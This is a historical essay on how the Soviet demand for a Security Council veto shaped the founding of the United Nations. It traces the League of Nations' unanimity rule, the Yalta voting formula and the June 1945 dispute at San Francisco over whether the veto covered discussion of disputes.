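# The Security Council veto as the price of Soviet founding membership in the United Nations

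## The Security Council, the League of Nations and the Soviet Union before 1944

The Security Council is the United Nations organ with primary responsibility for international peace. It has fifteen members. China, France, Russia (which took over the Soviet seat in 1991), the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently, and the General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council can look into a dispute and recommend a settlement, which the parties are free to ignore. It can also respond to a threat to the peace or an act of aggression with enforcement action (sanctions or military force) under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the organization's founding treaty. Decisions under Chapter VII bind every member state.

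Each Council member has one vote. At first the Council had eleven members and a decision needed seven votes; since an enlargement in 1965 it has needed nine of fifteen. Any nine votes can carry a procedural matter, but on a question of substance, any of the five permanent members can defeat a proposal by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members support it. This power is called the veto, although the word does not appear in the Charter. A pamphlet that the American Historical Association (1946) published for soldiers' discussion groups explained the original rule and its one notable exception: a state involved in a dispute could not vote on how to settle it peacefully, but a permanent member could vote on sanctions against itself.

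The Soviet government made the veto its main condition for joining the United Nations when the wartime allies designed the organization in 1944 and 1945. Soviet diplomats called it the unanimity principle, meaning that the permanent members must agree before the Council acts. They came to that position after the Soviet Union had spent five years in the League of Nations, which then expelled it.

### The League's unanimity rule

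The victors of the First World War founded the League in 1920 as the first standing attempt at collective security, in which all members undertake to act together against an aggressor. Like the UN, it had an Assembly of all members and a smaller Council on which the leading powers sat permanently. Unlike the UN, it gave nearly every member a veto. Article 5 of its founding treaty required the agreement of every state represented at a meeting of either body, and a majority could decide only procedural matters (US State Department, Office of the Historian, *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, annotated edition). In *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2023), the lawyer Robert James counts up to 15 states with a veto in the Council and 58 in the Assembly when the League was at its largest.

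That count is too high for disputes between members, because Article 15 of the Covenant excluded the parties' votes. The Council could investigate a dispute and publish a report with recommendations. If every Council member apart from the parties accepted the report, League members could not go to war with a state that complied with it. If they failed to agree, each League member was free to act as it thought right. The Assembly could also take over a dispute, and its report had the same force if all the states on the Council and a majority of the other members accepted it, again excluding the parties. *The Future of the Covenant*, a pamphlet from the League's early days, used this exception to answer critics who feared that unanimity would paralyse the organization.

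Japan was the most prominent state disadvantaged by the exception. In February 1933 the Assembly adopted a resolution against Japan's conduct in Manchuria, the Chinese region that Japanese troops had seized. Only Japan voted no, and its vote did not count. James writes that Japan vetoed a condemnatory resolution, but this one passed. A month later, Japan gave notice that it would leave the League.

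The pamphlet's answer was sound for recommendations but much weaker for force. Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of the Covenant was deemed to have committed an act of war against all the others, who promised to cut off trade with it at once. No article made clear who would decide whether a breach had happened. An amendment that the Assembly adopted in 1921 would have left this decision to the Council, without counting the votes of the attacker and the victim, but it never came into force. The Council could only recommend what troops each government should contribute.

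### The Soviet Union at Geneva, 1934–1939

The Bolsheviks were initially hostile to the League. Its leading members, Britain and France, had sent soldiers against them in the Russian civil war, and Moscow saw the League as a club of capitalists and imperialists. Geoffrey Roberts's *A League of Their Own* describes how this hostility eased slowly in the 1920s and how Soviet policy changed sharply after Hitler announced Germany's withdrawal from the League in October 1933. France invited the Soviet Union to join a regional security pact and the League, and the Politburo agreed in December. The Soviet Union became a member in September 1934, with a permanent seat on the Council.

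Maxim Litvinov, the foreign commissar, became the League's most persistent advocate of collective action. Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in October 1935 tested that approach. The League imposed economic sanctions but left out coal, iron, steel and oil, and it lifted them the following July, after Italy had conquered Ethiopia. The Soviet Union and Romania were Italy's largest suppliers of oil. Moscow offered to stop its shipments if every other exporter did the same, but kept selling when they did not.

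Several governments responded to the failure by proposing to loosen the Covenant's obligations, hoping that the powers that had left would return. Litvinov said this would make the League safe for aggressors. The Soviet Union instead proposed a protocol, never adopted, that would have made sanctions mandatory on a three-quarters vote of the Council. This would have taken the veto over enforcement action away from every Council member, including the Soviet Union, which later insisted on such a veto in the United Nations.

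It is fair to question how seriously Moscow meant the three-quarters rule it offered in 1936. Many Western historians during the Cold War thought the whole Soviet campaign for collective security was a cover for Stalin's real aim, a bargain with Hitler. Roberts argues that the Russian archives have not supported this view and that Moscow wanted an alliance against Germany until talks with Britain and France broke down in the summer of 1939. Even if he is right, Moscow risked little by offering the rule, because the likely targets were Germany, Italy and Japan, and the Soviet Union could expect to vote with the majority.

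Stalin signed a non-aggression pact with Hitler in August 1939, and on 30 November the Red Army attacked Finland, which had refused Soviet demands for territory. Finland appealed to the League of Nations, but the Soviet government declined to attend the Assembly's debate. On 14 December the Assembly found that the Soviet Union had committed aggression, and the Council declared that it was no longer a member of the League. According to the Office of the Historian, the Council's resolution passed unanimously, with China, Greece and Yugoslavia abstaining and Iran and Peru absent.

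The Soviet Union's permanent seat had not protected it from expulsion. Article 16 allowed the Council to remove a state that had violated the Covenant if all the other members represented there agreed, so the accused state had no vote. The League had condemned two great powers, Japan over Manchuria and the Soviet Union over Finland, under clauses that excluded the accused power's vote. The Soviet Union was the only state ever expelled for aggression, though Japan, Italy and Germany had done as much or more to warrant expulsion. James reports that Stalin later cited the expulsion to justify his demand for a broad veto in the UN.

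### What Washington and Moscow learned

American planners began with the fact that the United States had never joined the League. President Woodrow Wilson had been its chief promoter, but the treaty fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the Senate. The League's designers had included a general veto partly to reassure the Senate, but opponents such as Senator Henry Cabot Lodge still objected to Article 10, a standing promise to defend the territory of every other member. They feared that it would bind them without a vote and take the decision for war away from Congress. The United States had therefore already rejected an organization in which it would have held a veto.

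The other lessons James attributes to the wartime leaders are that too many states could block a League decision, that the League could not command a military response, and that expelling a great power had left it with a grievance. The remedies conflict, because fewer vetoes would make action easier, but a great power without one could be outvoted and expelled, as the Soviet Union had been.

In *From 'Peace by Dictation' to International Organisation*, Justin Morris follows the planning in all three allied capitals and finds a shared belief that the League had collapsed because the great powers failed to co-operate, and that the war was being won because they did. Soviet officials also worried because they expected their country to be the only socialist state of any size in a body full of capitalist ones. Litvinov's planning commission wanted to limit the future assembly to a consultative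 role so that hostile states could not turn it against the Soviet Union. It worried in particular about a bloc of Latin American countries voting with Washington. One of them, Argentina, had helped lead the effort to expel the Soviet Union from the League in 1939.

### Roosevelt's four policemen

President Franklin Roosevelt's first idea for the peace gave assemblies little role. When Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign commissar, visited Washington in mid-1942, Roosevelt proposed that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China act as an international police force after the war. Stalin cabled back that the idea was "absolutely sound".

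Roosevelt set out a fuller version to Stalin in Tehran on 29 November 1943. The American minutes, in the Office of the Historian's *Bohlen Collection*, record a plan with three bodies. Some 35 states would meet from time to time to discuss issues and make recommendations. An executive committee of about ten would deal with food, health and economic questions. The third body, which he called "The Four Policemen", would respond at once to any threat to the peace. If the threat came from a small country, the four might close its borders and impose an embargo. In a graver case they would send an ultimatum and, if the country refused, bomb and possibly invade it. Roosevelt cited Italy's attack on Ethiopia in 1935, saying that four policemen could have closed the Suez Canal to Italian troops, whereas the League had argued and done nothing.

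Stalin asked whether the executive committee's decisions would bind the nations of the world. Roosevelt answered yes and no, and said he did not believe Congress would accept such a body's decision as binding on the United States. Stalin thought the small states of Europe would resent the arrangement, especially a Chinese right to police them. He also wanted the Allies to hold strong points around Germany and Japan, since he expected Germany to recover within 15 to 20 years. He suggested separate bodies for Europe and the Far East, but two days later agreed that there should be a single world organization.

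The minutes contain no voting rule for the four powers. Roosevelt described what they would do when they agreed, but the scheme had no provision for a quarrel among them or for aggression by one of them. A formal veto was unnecessary because the four had to take military action together, which ruled out action against any one of them.

The four policemen became five through bargaining among the big three. Morris shows that the Americans pressed for China and the British for France, and that the Soviet government had a low opinion of both but agreed in order to keep in step with Washington. The plan also became less dictatorial. By 1944 the great powers had concluded that smaller states would accept their leadership more readily inside a general organization in which every member had a place. The voting rule now mattered because a council with elected members, unlike a committee of policemen,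 could outvote a great power.

### Soviet plans for a council that decides unanimously

In the 1943 negotiations over the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration, an agency that would supply food and clothing to liberated countries, Soviet officials pressed for its four-power central committee to decide only by unanimous vote. They mostly failed, but the Soviet Union joined anyway. It stood to receive supplies, and the agency had no power to coerce anyone.

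Soviet planners included unanimity in their first draft for the security organization. Soon after Tehran, the government told Litvinov's commission to work out principles for a successor to the League. Boris Shtein, a former ambassador to Italy who had worked with Litvinov at Geneva, wrote the first paper, dated 16 December 1943. According to Roberts, it proposed a council of only Britain, China, the Soviet Union and the United States, which would decide by unanimity. An assembly would meet once a year to discuss what the council referred to it. Every member state would have to apply sanctions when the council directed, or lose its membership. Shtein also wanted the organization to deal only with security, because he thought social and economic work had distracted the League.

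Shtein's paper seems less of a reversal when compared with the three-quarters protocol of the 1930s. Like the protocol, it made sanctions mandatory and took away ordinary members' power to block them. But the great powers would now direct the system, and they could not be sanctioned without their own consent.

Litvinov supported unanimity but did not think it would be enough. In a long paper of April 1944, he argued that the League had failed because commitments between the great powers were vague, and that they needed precise agreements, including a division of the world into zones of responsibility. A colleague on the commission, Solomon Lozovsky, warned that an Anglo-American bloc might form against the Soviet Union after the war. In July Litvinov wrote that without separate great-power agreements the new organization would fail as the League had. His superiors dropped the agreements and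 the zones. Jacob Malik, the ambassador in Tokyo, had pointed out that a regional scheme would put Britain in four regional bodies, the United States in three and the Soviet Union in only two.

The memorandum that the Soviet government sent its allies on 12 August 1944 still required the consent of all the permanent members for any decision on enforcement action. It also accepted a fifth permanent seat, for France, and added elected members to the council. The confidential instructions to the Soviet delegation for the coming talks at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, named the council's role and composition and the unanimity of the great powers as the most important issue. With Litvinov's side agreements gone, the veto was the Soviet Union's main remaining safeguard against a hostile majority.

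### Two claims about the veto

People have argued about the bargain since the Charter was new. The American Historical Association pamphlet reported the critics' view that a peace system is an illusion if one great power can block sanctions against itself or a state it favours. In reply, it questioned whether any of the five permanent members would have ratified a Charter without the veto, and doubted that American opinion would have accepted one.

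James quotes a modern version of each position. The jurist Richard Goldstone has no doubt that China, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States would have stayed out of the UN without permanent seats and the veto. Defenders of the veto often go beyond this claim about joining and say that the veto also kept the Soviet Union in the UN through the years when it was regularly outvoted, and so preserved the organization. By contrast, the legal scholar Jennifer Trahan blames the veto, or the threat of it, for much of the Council's failure to respond to genocide and other mass atrocities. A broader form of this criticism is that the veto disabled the UN as a system of collective security from the start.

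The claims are compatible. If the Soviet Union stayed because the Council could not act against it, the rule that kept it a member also prevented enforcement action against it and any state it chose to protect.

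## The voting rule agreed at Yalta

By the summer of 1944 the American, British and Soviet governments agreed that each permanent member should have a veto over enforcement action. They disagreed on the narrower question of whether a permanent member could vote on a dispute to which it was a party, and this disagreement held up the new organization until February 1945.

Whether a permanent member could vote on its own disputes mattered because its vote was also a veto. If Britain had a dispute with China and could vote on it, Britain alone could stop the Council from recommending arbitration. The American and British governments wanted an abstention rule, under which no party to a dispute, including a permanent member, could vote on it. The other members could then recommend arbitration even if Britain objected. The League had followed the same principle when it expelled the Soviet Union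 in 1939. The Soviet government wanted permanent members to vote on everything, including their own disputes.

### Deadlock at Dumbarton Oaks

State Department planners gave Roosevelt an outline of a world organization at the end of December 1943 and developed it into a memorandum for the allies over the following months. According to Roberts in *A League of Their Own*, the memorandum adopted the unanimity principle but called for a special procedure, which it did not specify, for disputes involving a permanent member. Soviet officials were happy to discuss such a procedure, provided it did not weaken unanimity.

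The three delegations met at Dumbarton Oaks on 21 August 1944. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, made several concessions. He accepted that the organization would deal with economic and social questions as well as security, that states outside the wartime alliance could join, and that there would be no international air force. But he had strict instructions to oppose any reduction of the veto, and he rejected American and British efforts to find a formula that would limit it in some cases. The secretary of his delegation, M. M. Yunin, later reported that this had been the hardest question of the conference.

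Gromyko also proposed that all sixteen Soviet republics be separate members. The Americans were so afraid of a leak that they called this the "X-matter". Stalin defended the idea in a message to Roosevelt on 7 September, pointing out that some of the republics had larger populations and more political weight than countries that everyone expected to be founders. The message appears in the Soviet edition of their letters, *Correspondence between the Chairman of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* and the wartime presidents.

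The next morning Roosevelt tried to settle the voting question in person. Edward Stettinius, the under secretary of state, brought Gromyko to the president's bedroom at the White House and recorded the 35-minute talk in his diary (*Extracts From the Personal Diary of the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius)*). Roosevelt said that in America a husband and wife in trouble could always state their case but never vote on it, and he traced the idea to the country's founders. He added that the Soviet plan would have difficulty in the Senate. He also offered to let the Council decide by a simple majority instead of two-thirds, if that would help Gromyko at home. Gromyko asked questions and was gracious about the answers. He indicated that he could yield on every open point except voting.

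Stettinius met Gromyko and the British delegate, Sir Alexander Cadogan, the same day to settle the remaining points. He and Cadogan agreed to restore a clause on expelling members, apparently as a concession to Gromyko. Although the League of Nations had expelled the Soviet Union in 1939, the Soviet Union had little to fear from the new clause because it could veto its own expulsion.

Roosevelt then cabled Stalin. He had asked his staff to include the example of the husband and wife, but the cable Stalin received made the more formal argument that parties to a dispute had never voted on their own case since the founding of the United States. Roosevelt warned that smaller nations would think the great powers were trying to set themselves above the law. His wording made no exception for enforcement action, so taken literally it would have denied a permanent member a vote on sanctions against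 itself if it was a party to the dispute. The American position at this stage was therefore further from the Soviet one than the rule the two governments later agreed.

A draft compromise of 13 September did not end the deadlock. Stalin replied to Roosevelt the next day in a telegram that the State Department published as *Marshal Stalin to President Roosevelt*. He wrote that the Council could act only when all four great powers agreed, even if the matter directly concerned one of them, and that otherwise the agreement reached at Tehran would come to nothing. Roosevelt's "four policemen" proposal had not included a voting rule, so Stalin was reading a good deal into it. He also endorsed the original American idea of a special procedure, which seems to contradict the rest of the message. The most likely explanation is that the procedure, as described in the memorandum, did not explicitly take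 away the vote of a party to a dispute, and Stalin was holding Washington to that vaguer version.

Stalin gave a more revealing reason further down. He said that unanimity presupposed that the powers did not suspect one another, and that the Soviet Union could not ignore "certain absurd prejudices" that often kept other countries from judging it objectively. He expected a council of mostly capitalist states to be biased in any case involving the Soviet Union. In his view, the abstention rule that Roosevelt called fair play would let its opponents judge it.

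The conference ended with the voting rule unsettled. In a public speech in November, Stalin said that the delegations had solved nine-tenths of the security problems unanimously, and that the organization would be effective only if the great powers continued to act that way.

### Roosevelt's proposal of December 1944

On 5 December Roosevelt sent Stalin and Churchill a text for the missing section on voting. It required seven votes out of eleven, one more than a simple majority and one fewer than a two-thirds majority. Except on procedural matters, the seven had to include all the permanent members, but a party to a dispute would abstain from decisions on its peaceful settlement.

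The proviso was a compromise in which Roosevelt kept the abstention rule for investigating disputes and making recommendations but dropped it for imposing sanctions or using force. A permanent member accused of aggression could therefore veto any action against itself. That gave Stalin most of what he had asked for in September.

Stalin still rejected the proposal in his reply of 27 December, arguing that it breached the principle of unanimity. According to Roberts, he also feared that small states could exploit any gap in the veto to sow discord among the great powers.

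Roosevelt came close to accepting the Soviet demand for unanimity. Stettinius, the secretary of state, noted on 10 January that the president felt encouraged about pressing the American view on Stalin. The next day Roosevelt met members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. According to *Extracts From the Diary of Edward R. Stettinius, Jr., Secretary of State*, Assistant Secretary Dean Acheson reported that Roosevelt had gone further than expected towards the Soviet position. Roosevelt thought that the United States would probably have to yield on unanimity and that the Russians would yield on their "seventeen votes", one for the Soviet Union and one for each republic. Britain accepted the December formula. In Moscow, officials preparing for the summit advised Stalin and Molotov to keep to a hard line.

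When the three leaders met at Yalta, in the Crimea, in February 1945, Roosevelt half expected to abandon the American voting proposal, and the Soviet delegation had been advised to keep rejecting it.

### How the formula worked

The text Roosevelt proposed in December became the Yalta formula, with one minor drafting change, and later Article 27 of the Charter. At Yalta, Stettinius read out lists of the decisions it covered. Charles Bohlen, a State Department official who interpreted for Roosevelt, included the lists in his minutes of 6 February 1945, which the Office of the Historian publishes in the *Foreign Relations of the United States* volume on Malta and Yalta. The table groups the main decisions by class.

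| Class of decision | What the Council decides | Votes needed, out of eleven | A permanent member that is a party to the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural matters | How it runs its own business | Any seven | Votes, but has no veto |
| Peaceful settlement | Whether a dispute is likely to threaten the peace; whether to call on the parties to settle it; whether to recommend a method, ask the international court for advice or involve a regional body | Seven, including every permanent member that is not a party | Abstains |
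| Enforcement action | Whether there is a threat to the peace or a breach of it; what measures to take; whether a regional body may use force | Seven, including all five permanent members | Votes, and can veto |

Stettinius gave no list of procedural matters. The Dumbarton Oaks proposals had a "Procedure" section, which covered matters such as choosing a president, setting up committees, meeting away from headquarters and inviting a state to join a discussion that affected it. The formula did not specify that this section was complete, or who would decide whether a doubtful question was procedural.

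Several other decisions also needed the votes of all five permanent members, with no abstentions. They included recommendations to admit, suspend or expel a member, the choice of a Secretary-General, agreements to supply armed forces, and plans for regulating armaments. Because expulsion required its vote, the Soviet Union could not again lose its membership against its will.

Under the rule in the middle row, a permanent member that is not a party to a dispute keeps its veto over peaceful settlement, so it can protect a friendly state. The Council can only make recommendations at this stage. The Dumbarton Oaks text allowed it to recommend "appropriate procedures or methods of adjustment", such as arbitration, but did not mention recommending the terms of a settlement.

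At Yalta Churchill tested the formula on Hong Kong, a British colony that China wanted back. If China brought a complaint to the Council, neither China nor Britain could vote on how to settle the matter peacefully, because both would be parties to the dispute, even though both were permanent members. A recommendation would need seven votes from the remaining nine members, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, and so at least four of the six elected members. With those votes, the Council could call on Britain to negotiate or go to arbitration, and Britain could not prevent it.

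But Britain could ignore the recommendation. To go further, the Council would have to decide that the failure to settle the dispute was a threat to the peace. That decision counts as enforcement action, so Britain could vote again and veto it. Churchill concluded that Britain would not have to return Hong Kong unless it chose to.

Stalin's example was the Suez Canal, which ran through Egypt but which Britain wanted to keep under its control. Egypt would be a member of the Assembly but would sit on the Council only if the Assembly elected it. If it was not elected, Britain would abstain on peaceful settlement, and a recommendation would need seven of the remaining ten votes, including those of all four other permanent members. If the recommendation passed and Britain refused to comply, Britain could still veto any penalty.

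The two cases have the same result for Britain, but the rule was less comfortable for the Soviet Union. Britain could hope that the United States or France would veto an awkward recommendation on its behalf. The Soviet Union, the only communist state among the five, would have to abstain in a dispute of its own and rely on the goodwill of four governments it did not trust.

### The debate of 6 February

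Roosevelt opened the discussion at the third full session, on the afternoon of 6 February. He said he did not believe in eternal peace but thought fifty years of it possible. He then asked Stettinius to present the American case for the formula. Stettinius said that the permanent members had to be unanimous to preserve peace, and that the American people wanted a fair hearing for every member, large or small.

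Stalin asked what was new since December, and Roosevelt replied that nothing significant was. Molotov asked for a day to study the paper, particularly the effect of the drafting change.

Churchill then spoke in favour. He had disliked the Dumbarton Oaks proposals because he doubted that they took account of the position of the three great powers, but the new version had removed his worries. He thought the three should let smaller countries state their grievances freely, so that they did not seem to be trying to rule the world. He called this a "proud submission". Britain gave up little by it, as he more or less admitted with the Hong Kong example, because the veto would still protect Britain after everyone had spoken.

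Stalin attacked this weakness directly. He said China would not be satisfied with expressing an opinion about Hong Kong, or Egypt about Suez. They would want a decision. He asked which power Churchill had in mind when he talked about ruling the world. It could not be Britain or the United States, Stalin said, so that left the Soviet Union. Churchill answered that he meant all three together. Stalin remarked drily that two great powers had already accepted a document that would clear them of the charge, but the third had not.

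Stalin was more concerned with preventing quarrels among the three powers, which he considered the main task. He said that none of the three leaders would go to war with the others while they lived, but in ten years they might all be gone, and a new generation would not remember what the war had been like. He apologized for not having studied the Dumbarton Oaks proposals in detail and checked his understanding of the voting formula, which was correct. Permanent members could vote on sanctions even if they were parties to the conflict, but parties to a dispute could not vote if it could be settled peacefully.

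Stalin admitted to the accusation that the Russians spent too much time on voting technique. He said that all decisions were made by votes and that his government was "interested in the decisions, not in the discussions". He added that China or Egypt would find friends in the Assembly if they complained about Britain. Churchill and Stettinius both assured him that the organization's power could not be directed against a permanent member.

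This did not fully answer Stalin's concern. He said that his colleagues in Moscow could not forget December 1939, when the League of Nations had expelled the Soviet Union at the instigation of Britain and France and mobilized world opinion against it, and that some people had even spoken of a crusade. Churchill replied that the British and French governments had been very angry at the time, and that the Dumbarton Oaks proposals made any such action impossible. Stalin said he was thinking of the mobilization of opinion against one country, not of expulsion.

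Stalin had found the formula's limit. A veto could stop the Council from expelling or punishing the Soviet Union, but no voting rule could stop other countries from denouncing it. Churchill could only say that this might happen to any nation and that he doubted Roosevelt or Stalin would lead a savage attack on Britain. Roosevelt's answer closely followed a brief his delegation had prepared that day, the Office of the Historian's *United States Delegation Memorandum*. He said the world would learn of any differences among the great powers whatever the voting procedure, and nobody could keep them out of the Assembly. He added that free discussion in the Council would show that the powers had confidence in each other.

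The American argument relied heavily on the word "discussion", which did not fit the formula very well. Four days earlier Stettinius had told Roosevelt, in his *Memorandum of Suggested Action Items for the President*, that a party to a dispute would lose its vote only on discussion. In fact it would lose its vote on a series of decisions, including whether the dispute endangered peace and what the Council should recommend. The lists that Stettinius read out at Yalta omitted the decision to discuss a dispute, and the same governments later quarrelled over this omission at San Francisco.

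### Soviet acceptance and the extra seats

The next afternoon the three leaders started with Poland. Stalin said that Molotov had proposals on the subject but that they were not yet typed, and suggested returning to Dumbarton Oaks in the meantime. Molotov then announced that the Soviet government accepted the formula and said he had no comments to offer. According to the Office of the Historian's *Bohlen Minutes* for 7 February, he explained that Stettinius's report and Churchill's remarks had made the matter clear. He said the proposals "fully guaranteed the unity of the Great Powers" in preserving peace, which had been the main Soviet purpose at Dumbarton Oaks.

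Molotov then turned immediately to the Soviet republics. He said Moscow would no longer ask for sixteen seats and would be satisfied if three republics, or at least two, became founding members. The three were Ukraine, Byelorussia (the minutes call it White Russia) and Lithuania, which the Soviet Union had annexed in 1940. He cited their size and importance, and said they had been the first to face the German invasion and had made the greatest sacrifices. He also compared them to the British dominions, such as Canada and Australia, which had gradually become recognized internationally as separate states.

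Roosevelt welcomed the agreement on voting but avoided answering the request. He said that giving the larger nations more than one vote might undermine the rule of one vote for each member, and that the foreign ministers should study the question. Churchill responded more warmly, saying that Britain could not join any organization that excluded the dominions, so he had "great sympathy" with a country that had a single voice against several British ones. But he had only just heard the proposal and wanted to consult London before giving a precise answer.

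The Soviet Union got two of the three seats. By 10 February Roosevelt had agreed to support seats for Ukraine and Byelorussia, but he was already worried about the reaction at home, and he wrote to Stalin that day that Americans might point out that the United States had only one vote in the Assembly. Stalin was prepared to let the United States have extra votes too. The Americans considered the offer but never took it up. Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins was still writing about a possible request on 13 February, according to the Office of the Historian's *List of papers*.

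The leaders left the arrangement out of the public announcement of the Yalta results. When it came out, it caused more anger in Washington than its importance seemed to justify. Time's *The Tangled Web* pointed out that the Assembly could do little more than talk, since the Council held the power, but that small countries valued their equality in the Assembly for exactly that reason. Senator James Fulbright, who had just made a speech in favour of world co-operation, asked why the government could not have announced the deal with the other results. Ukraine and Byelorussia joined the UN as founding members later that year.

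### Why Stalin accepted

Stalin rejected the voting formula on 27 December but accepted practically the same text six weeks later. Roberts considers three explanations: Stalin traded his objection for the extra seats, misunderstood what he was accepting, or put great-power unity first.

Moscow was more likely trying to settle both of the questions left over from Dumbarton Oaks than trading one for the other. It probably hoped that giving way on voting would make its allies more receptive on the seats for the republics, and it may have hoped for the same effect on Poland, which Molotov took up later that afternoon. A trade is plausible because Molotov asked for the seats in the same speech in which he accepted the voting formula. Roosevelt had also linked the two questions in January, although he expected the Americans to give in on voting and the Russians on the republics. But Molotov accepted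 the formula before he asked for the seats, attached no condition, and received no promise from Roosevelt or Churchill that day. Moreover, two additional votes in an Assembly that could only make recommendations would not have made up for a real loss of power in the Council.

Stalin seems to have understood the voting rule as it was written. He had already turned down the same formula in December, with reasons, and on 6 February he accurately described how it treated parties to a dispute. His complaint about the mobilization of opinion is also hard to explain if he thought he could silence the Council. Molotov then had a night to go through the paper. The case for a misunderstanding rests mainly on Stalin's own remarks that he had not studied the proposals in detail and that they were hard to follow by ear. Some historians think he believed he had kept a veto over what the Council could discuss,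 and the Soviet delegation did claim one at San Francisco. The text left open whether a permanent member that was not a party to a dispute could block discussion of it, so each government could interpret that point in its own way.

Roberts thinks that Stalin had "something deeper in mind" and cared more about creating an organization that would hold the great powers together for fifty years than about the risk that the Council would become a platform for attacks on the Soviet Union. This fits what Stalin said at Yalta and the reason Molotov gave for accepting. But Stalin had also appealed to unity when he refused in September and again in December, so a concern for unity can't by itself explain why he changed his mind.

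By 7 February, Churchill had endorsed the voting formula in front of Stalin, and the Soviet Union was the only one of the three powers that had not accepted it. Stalin's joke about the third power shows that he had noticed. Until then he could present the absolute veto as a defence of unity, but now insisting on it would divide the allies. He had also heard Churchill and Stettinius say directly that the organization could not act against a permanent member, a protection the Soviet Union had lacked in 1939.

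Stalin gave up little by comparison, only a vote on non-binding recommendations in disputes to which his country was a party. The American press saw this at once. Time's *The Yalta Conference's Implications for the Future* reported that Stalin had conceded nothing on the veto over action against a great power or any other country accused of aggression. Roosevelt had made the concession on enforcement two months before Yalta, when he limited the abstention rule to peaceful settlement.

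## The fight over the veto at San Francisco

The conference that wrote the UN Charter opened in San Francisco on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after Roosevelt's death. About fifty delegations attended. The sponsoring powers (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) asked them to approve the Dumbarton Oaks proposals with the Yalta formula added. Committee III/1, which handled the Security Council's structure and procedures, argued over the formula from mid-May to mid-June. Wilcox (1945) reports in *The Yalta Voting Formula* that the debate grew so heated that people called the committee's room the "Madison Square Garden" of San Francisco, after the New York boxing venue.

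Many small and middle-sized states at San Francisco wanted to limit the veto to enforcement action, but the great powers refused. While the sponsoring governments were drafting their reply to these states, the Soviet Union fell into a dispute with the other four permanent members, who rejected its demand that the veto cover even the decision to discuss a dispute.

### The case against a veto on conciliation

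Herbert Evatt, the Australian minister for external affairs and a former High Court judge, led the smaller states. He accepted that a great power would not go to war just because a council had outvoted it, so he was willing to keep the veto for sanctions and military force. He told reporters that he did not mind "a veto on a shooting-match", since the big powers would have to do the shooting, but he objected to one on "a talking match". Dee writes in *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter* that some twenty countries tried to restrict the veto, and most did not make Evatt's exception for force.

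On 17 May Evatt told the committee that if permanent members outside a dispute kept their veto over its peaceful settlement, one of them could stop the Council from promoting a settlement even if the ten other members and both parties wanted it. That power would not have risked any troops or money by letting the others make a recommendation.

New Zealand's delegation, under Prime Minister Peter Fraser, said that the meaning of the formula was far from clear and invited the sponsors to explain which decisions the veto affected. Only the British delegate, Sir Alexander Cadogan, accepted. He gave his personal opinion that a veto could block a recommendation but not an inquiry into a dispute. Evatt, the veto's leading critic, replied that on a strict legal reading it covered every step of peaceful settlement, including inquiry. His reading proved correct.

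*Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable to Australia's acting prime minister, lists fourteen delegations that supported Australia in the debate, including Canada, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and Egypt. Only Ukraine, Byelorussia, Czechoslovakia, Norway and Yugoslavia spoke for the sponsors. South Africa said it would vote for the formula to keep the great powers together, not because it thought the formula was good.

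France gave the same reason, although it had proposed amendments that would have limited the veto to the Council's decisions, exempting recommendations. It had also considered refusing its permanent seat and speaking for the smaller countries instead, but changed its mind before the conference. France also had a more selfish motive. James quotes a French diplomat who advised Paris that the veto might sometimes be a grave annoyance but could also keep the Council out of France's own affairs. During the conference, French troops entered Syria and Lebanon without the consent of either government.

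Evatt's amendment would have removed the veto from all arrangements for the peaceful settlement of disputes, so that any seven of the eleven members could order an inquiry or recommend a solution. He also suggested requiring three vetoes to defeat a motion, and letting a regional body act when a veto had blocked the Council. He particularly disliked the rule that every permanent member had to ratify any change to the Charter. He said this gave the great powers a veto "in perpetuity", because they could also veto any attempt to take it away.

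### The 23 questions

On 18 May the committee set up a subcommittee to clear up doubts about the formula. The Soviet representative suggested that the members outside the sponsoring group put their questions in writing. The Australians drafted fifteen, and the subcommittee delivered the full list on 22 May. Evatt counted 22 questions, but they became known as the 23 questions. Most were about whether the veto applied to each of the steps the Council might take in a dispute. Question 19 was about who would decide if members disagreed over whether a matter was procedural, and whether the veto applied to that decision too.

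The sponsors found it hard to reply. The Soviet delegation changed its mind and wanted to issue only a general statement, while the British felt they had promised specific answers. Leo Pasvolsky, the State Department official who had led the American drafting of the UN plan, told his colleagues that the whole exercise came from an ill-considered Soviet remark, which he thought was meant to postpone the debate.

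Not all the American delegates who had to defend the formula believed in it. The State Department's *Minutes of the Fifty-Fifth Meeting (Executive Session) of the United States Delegation* (1945) record their discussion of a draft reply on 26 May. Pasvolsky said he was "thoroughly satisfied" with the Yalta rule. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, the most influential Republican on foreign policy, said he accepted it only because he was forced to. Nelson Rockefeller, who managed relations with Latin America, thought it impossible to justify a unanimity rule for peaceful settlement. Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, said he could agree to something he did not believe in but would not say he believed in it.

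Pasvolsky argued that there were only three ways for the Council to vote: unanimity of all members, as in the League; a simple majority; or a majority that included the great powers. Since the great powers would never accept a simple majority, he said, the choice was between the Yalta formula and League-style paralysis. Vandenberg objected, correctly, that there were other alternatives. Evatt's plan kept great-power unanimity for the use of force and used a majority of seven for all earlier steps.

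Roosevelt's promise bound the delegation. Stettinius, who led it, reported that Molotov and Gromyko regarded the formula as a definite agreement by the late president and would treat any attempt to change it as a breach of faith. The delegates decided unanimously not to raise the matter with Moscow.

### The crisis of 1–7 June 1945

The draft reply promised that the parties to a dispute could always get a hearing in the Council. The Soviet delegation had asked its government for a ruling on the American and British interpretation, and Gromyko brought the answer to a meeting of the five permanent members on the evening of 1 June. Moscow held that the veto applied to the discussion and consideration of a dispute, except that a party to the dispute could not vote. This would let a permanent member stop the Council from discussing a dispute between two other countries.

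The other four powers rejected the Soviet interpretation the next day. Stettinius said the United States could not sign a Charter based on it, and Vandenberg and Senator Tom Connally, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, warned that the Senate would not approve such a Charter. Lord Halifax, who was leading the British delegation, called the Soviet view entirely unacceptable. The Chinese and French delegates sided with the Americans and British in milder terms.

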